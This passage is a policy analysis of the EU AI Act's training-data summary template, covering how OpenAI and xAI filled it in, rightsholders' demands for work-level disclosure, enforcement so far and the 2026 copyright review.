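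The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, and only for text, although it also ticked images, audio and video for public datasets. This could be correct under the 3% rule, but only if its public data in each of those other modalities came from at least 34 datasets, none of them above the threshold, since with fewer at least one would exceed it. OpenAI also doesn't say which versions of Common Crawl it used. Each version covers a different period, so a publisher can't tell which one to search for its pages. The AI Accountability Lab found the same omission at most providers.

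OpenAI's description of its text data mentions general web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code, but not news. Under the January outline, OpenAI would have had to tick the box for news or leave it empty, so a newspaper would at least have known whether OpenAI said it used news.

In the field for the domain list, OpenAI gives categories instead of domains, such as technical repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives nearly the same categories in the same order. xAI names no public dataset either, and in the space for listing large ones, it refers to "publicly available sources from the Internet". Both companies describe the private data they obtained from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". Companies filling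 in the template are supposed to describe the nature of such data, for instance whether it includes personal or copyright-protected material, but neither company does.

OpenAI and xAI are not unusual. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawled. The final template kept the domain list, but the large providers had given a description instead.

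Their best defence is that the Commission's notice twice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", which a provider could read as permission to describe its sites instead of naming them. This reading seems weak because the Commission asks for domain names in the template, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file, which would be unnecessary for a sentence about categories. The Commission also explicitly protected trade secrets in the field on illegal content, but not in the field on domains.

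### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also launched a complaint tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

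No company appears to have been fined over a summary by early December. The AI Office will find it easier to act against a company that published nothing than one that filled in every field vaguely, so its harder decision will be whether to accept categories in place of domain names. The Commission had reserved the right to review the template before enforcement began. OpenAI's September 2026 summary still uses the July 2025 fields, so any review seems to have left them unchanged.

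No provider seems to have shown publicly that it lost a trade secret by publishing a summary. This is weak evidence that the template is harmless, because the large providers have withheld the domain names they were most worried about disclosing. The closest thing to a test is xAI's challenge to a similar disclosure law in California. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that xAI argued the law forces it to reveal trade secrets in violation of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take private property. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

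## What rightsholders demanded and what they received

Rightsholders had asked each provider to disclose its sources work by work, which is much more than the domain names that the large providers left out. According to the European AI Office, the rightsholders and NGOs that answered its 2024 consultation wanted this for test data as well as training data. They also argued that providers should not be able to use trade secrets to withhold essential information.

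### Why they wanted every work listed

An author who sues over AI training has to prove that the provider used their work. The European Federation of Journalists' *No concessions to Big Tech*, a statement on the January outline, called this almost impossible unless the provider discloses its specific training material. Hanna Möllers, a lawyer at the DJV, the federation's German affiliate, criticised the outline for requiring no evidence about individual works. "None of the information provided will help authors in court," she said.

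If a provider listed a newspaper's domain in its summary, a journalist who writes for the paper could show that the provider had used something from the site. But she couldn't prove that it had used her article, because crawlers miss some pages and filters remove others.

An owner who would rather sell a licence than sue has a similar problem. The provider may already have a copy of the archive, and it has little reason to pay while the owner can't prove that. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for the French copyright council CSPLA, saw evidence that providers respond to owners' enquiries by asking them to name the works and the sources the works were supposedly taken from. The owner can name the works, but usually only the provider knows the sources. Bensamoun and Ferreira called this burden insurmountable, though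 they conceded that providers can struggle to answer constant and sometimes vague requests from millions of people. A public list would spare both sides much of this correspondence.

Their own proposal required more detail where the legal risk was higher. For works in the public domain or under a free licence, a provider would give only general information. For everything else, it would state the legal basis for collecting the data and, for scraped pages, list each URL and the date of collection. For news, this comes close to a list of works because most articles have their own URL, and the date lets an owner check whether an opt-out was already in place. It is also easier to produce than a true list of works. Copyright arises without registration, so a provider has no register in which to look up who owns a page or whether it is protected, but its crawler can record URLs and dates automatically.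 URLs are less helpful to a novelist whose book someone else uploaded under another title.

Bensamoun and Ferreira replied to objections about length that it does not matter if a provider has to fill in billions of lines, because AI companies handle data on that scale every day.

The European Commission refused to require work-level detail, the rightsholders' main demand, reasoning in its notice that such detail would go beyond "just a 'summary'". It did not rely on trade secrets for this, although it did when explaining why the domain list is only partial.

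Bensamoun and Ferreira had argued in advance that a summary may leave out the provider's techniques but not the training content. Their reading is possible, since a complete list could still count as a summary, just as a library catalogue lists every book and is far shorter than the books. But Recital 107 refers to listing the "main" collections, which would be odd if legislators had wanted every item. The Commission's reading seems to me to fit the text better but to serve the purpose less well, because owners often can't enforce their rights without knowing which works a provider used.

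### Ingredients and recipe

The journalists answered the trade-secret claim by comparing training data to food. Möllers said that manufacturers are not harmed by listing all their ingredients, and that "only the recipe, not the ingredients, can be a trade secret". Bensamoun and Ferreira had made the same comparison in December 2024, and the AI Office used it in January 2025 to explain the outline that Möllers was attacking. They could all use it because they differed on which information counted as ingredients and which as the recipe.

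Bensamoun and Ferreira counted every scraped URL among the ingredients, and techniques such as filtering and tokenization (cutting text into tokens) as the recipe. Möllers counted individual works as ingredients. The AI Office included only the larger datasets and domains, but in January it also wanted the amount of data from each kind of source, which the Commission later treated as part of the recipe. Industry respondents wanted to keep works and URLs secret too, which would leave little to disclose beyond general categories.

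The comparison with food labels helps the journalists less than they suggest. A food label names flour, but not the farm that grew the wheat. By that standard, the general entries in CCIA's form would be enough. A newspaper looking for its own articles is asking for more detail than a food label gives. But EU food labels list ingredients in order of weight, so they reveal something about proportions, which the final template mostly leaves out.

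Möllers's claim that ingredients can never be a trade secret also goes too far, because a complete list of sources may qualify as a compilation. But an individual author only needs to know about one article or site.

### What Open Future and Mozilla wanted

The AI Office grouped rightsholders and NGOs together, but Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted the summary to serve privacy, research, consumer protection and non-discrimination as well as copyright. Their joint *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) asked for the owner and size of every dataset, its share of the total, and a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, but not for a list of works. For licensed content, providers would name the source and say whether the deal was exclusive.

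Open Future and Mozilla also wanted to know how providers filter data, including the measures used to set cut-off points. Bensamoun and Ferreira had been willing to let providers keep filtering secret. The difference makes sense because a researcher who studies bias needs to know what a provider removed and in what proportions it mixed the rest, whereas an author mainly needs to know whether the data includes a particular work. But providers also have the strongest case for treating proportions and filters as trade secrets, so their demands here conflicted more sharply with CCIA's legitimate concerns than the journalists' demands did.

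Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), sent with Mozilla in January, again asked that providers list all datasets, or at least those above a threshold well below 5%. It warned that a provider could split Common Crawl by language or by domain ending, such as .be, until each part fell below the threshold. A single threshold for all modalities would also leave text under-reported, because text takes up less space than video. The feedback also asked for details of anonymisation, so that people could judge whether a provider had used their personal data.

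The 3% rule in the final template, which counts each modality separately and bans splitting, met several of these points. Many others had also commented, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to Open Future and Mozilla. The two organisations got almost nothing on filtering and anonymisation.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) gave the final template a mixed review in July. Warso found that it kept the blueprint's categories of data sources, coverage of every training stage and broad list of legitimate interests. She objected that the Commission had reduced the detail, and predicted that general descriptions would invite "corporate boilerplate". She also worried that a provider could present a new release as an update of an old model to get the 2027 deadline. The article does not mention the improved dataset threshold, so it somewhat understates what the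 campaign gained.

Rightsholders were much angrier. On 30 July 2025, IFPI, the recording industry's international body, published the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders*, signed by 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers, producers and others. They denied that the template would give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used, called the claim a betrayal of the Act's objectives, and said the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. The last complaint is fair about their main demand, but less fair about the domain list, which the Commission kept despite industry's objections.

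In *AI*, the European Federation of Journalists' response to the final template, Möllers said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread". The federation also complained that companies could avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets. The template contains no general exemption for trade secrets, though its rule on private datasets comes close to one.

### A small news site looks for its articles

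Suppose a local news site opted out through robots.txt in early 2024, and it ranks 900,000th by size among the 2 million domains a provider scraped. A correct list would include only the 200,000 largest. The site's editor would learn almost nothing from its absence, because sites the provider never scraped would be absent too.

The crawler names and months of collection are more useful, because the editor can look for those crawlers in the site's server logs. Visits after the opt-out would be good evidence that a crawler had ignored it, but not that the provider trained on the articles. Finding the articles in a named public dataset would not be good evidence of training either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says summaries will help rightsholders assess how far providers met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The summary does help this site's editor assess the crawling,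 but it is much less helpful for assessing the training.

The editor can then ask the provider directly. In its notice, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, "upon request", whether they scraped an unlisted domain and used protected works from it for training. A competitor might try to reconstruct the full list by asking about thousands of domains, but the provider could prevent that by answering only people who show that they control the domain.

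The Commission made the mechanism a voluntary recommendation, with no deadline for replies and no penalty for failing to reply. Scannell and Moore, partners at the Irish law firm William Fry, point out in *The EU's AI training data template* that providers need neither grant a request nor respond to it. The Commission would have found it hard to base a binding version on Article 53(1)(d), which obliges providers to publish a summary but not to answer questions. The incentives are also poor, because a provider that respected the opt-out can safely say so, while one that ignored it would be giving whoever asked evidence for a lawsuit.

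If the provider stays silent, the Commission suggests mediation or the courts, and mentions Article 8 of the IP Enforcement Directive (2004/48). That article lets a court in infringement proceedings order a party to disclose the origin and distribution networks of infringing goods or services, if the claimant's request is justified and proportionate. The editor would therefore normally have to bring a case before finding out whether it was worth bringing. The article also suits counterfeit goods better than training data, and a court might not accept that a dataset's contents are the "origin" of an infringing service.

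Article 6 of the same directive seems more suitable, because it lets a court order the other side to produce specified evidence. But the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence to support the claim, so whether the editor can get such an order could depend on the server logs. Some national laws give claimants more help. Bensamoun and Ferreira mention a French procedure for gathering evidence, and note that under French law a company cannot invoke trade secrecy against judicial authorities using their investigative powers.

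Rightsholders had also hoped for a cheaper procedure, in which they would complain to the AI Office and the provider would have to prove that it had not used the work. The Commission ruled this out, saying in its notice that the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content. A large publisher on the domain list is better placed because it can open licensing talks with proof that the provider used its site. Scannell and Moore expect the template to favour deals with large publishers and intermediaries for a similar reason.

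### The copyright review of 2026

The European Parliament took up the work-by-work demand in a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. In the recitals, Parliament called for a list of every protected item used in training and declared that mere information about third-party content is not a trade secret. In the numbered paragraphs, which contain its actual requests, it more modestly asked the Commission to keep improving the template with providers and other stakeholders.

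Two of Parliament's other ideas could do more for the small news site. One is to send documentation of sources to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, which could notify owners that a provider had used their content. This would meet much of the trade-secret objection, because competitors would not need to see the list. The other is the presumption of use, which CCIA Europe opposes. It would apply to providers that had not fully met the transparency obligations "set out in this resolution". Those obligations include the itemised list, so a provider could complete the current template perfectly and still face the presumption.

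The European Commission accepted neither idea in its formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It defended the template and repeated its recommendation on voluntary requests. But it promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need to license and enforce their rights, which suggests that it doesn't consider the summary enough by itself.

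Any such mechanism would probably come through copyright law. On 18 May 2026 the European Commission (2026) opened a call for evidence on its review of the 2019 Copyright Directive and on a possible new copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* explains that the two are separate for now and that the AI measures are expected in the new law. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' organisations, expects a proposal in the first quarter of 2027.

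A more detailed consultation followed from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). In its response, *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, asked for best practices for implementing the template and identifying crawlers, and for an EU registry of opt-outs. Wham (2026) had warned in September, in *Copyright & AI*, a post on CCIA's policy blog, that mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI innovation harder and more expensive.

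CCIA Europe's main contribution to this debate was an estimate that restricting commercial text and data mining would put €600 billion a year at risk in the EU. The figure comes from *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026), a study CCIA Europe launched on 3 June. The study states that CCIA Europe and Google commissioned it from Implement Consulting Group. CCIA Europe's press release, *Rewriting EU AI and Copyright Rules Puts €600 Billion at Risk* (2026), calls the study independent and does not mention who commissioned it.

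Thelle and colleagues base their estimate on Europe adopting generative AI widely over ten years, which would add €1.2 trillion to annual GDP. Using AI to invent and producing AI would add another €450 billion. Of this total, they calculate that Europe could lose €175 billion from a one-year delay in adoption, €275 billion from less powerful AI, €90 billion from weaker research and €60 billion from lost European AI development. The €1.2 trillion corresponds to a productivity gain of 0.8% a year, but they acknowledge that the gain falls to about 0.35% once AI displaces some of the growth expected from other technology. The headline figure is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

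The study by Thelle and colleagues also provides little evidence about the template. It supports its claim about weaker models with a reasoning benchmark on which the score fell from 0.51 to 0.25 without text and data mining, but a duty to disclose sources does not by itself remove any data. If rightsholders used the summaries to enforce valid opt-outs, providers would lose only works that the text and data mining exception never allowed them to copy, although fear of lawsuits might lead them to drop some lawful material too. The study lists "disproportionate transparency requirements" among its risks, but its summary includes them in the same €425 billion figure as mandatory licensing and unworkable opt-outs and gives no separate figure for disclosure.
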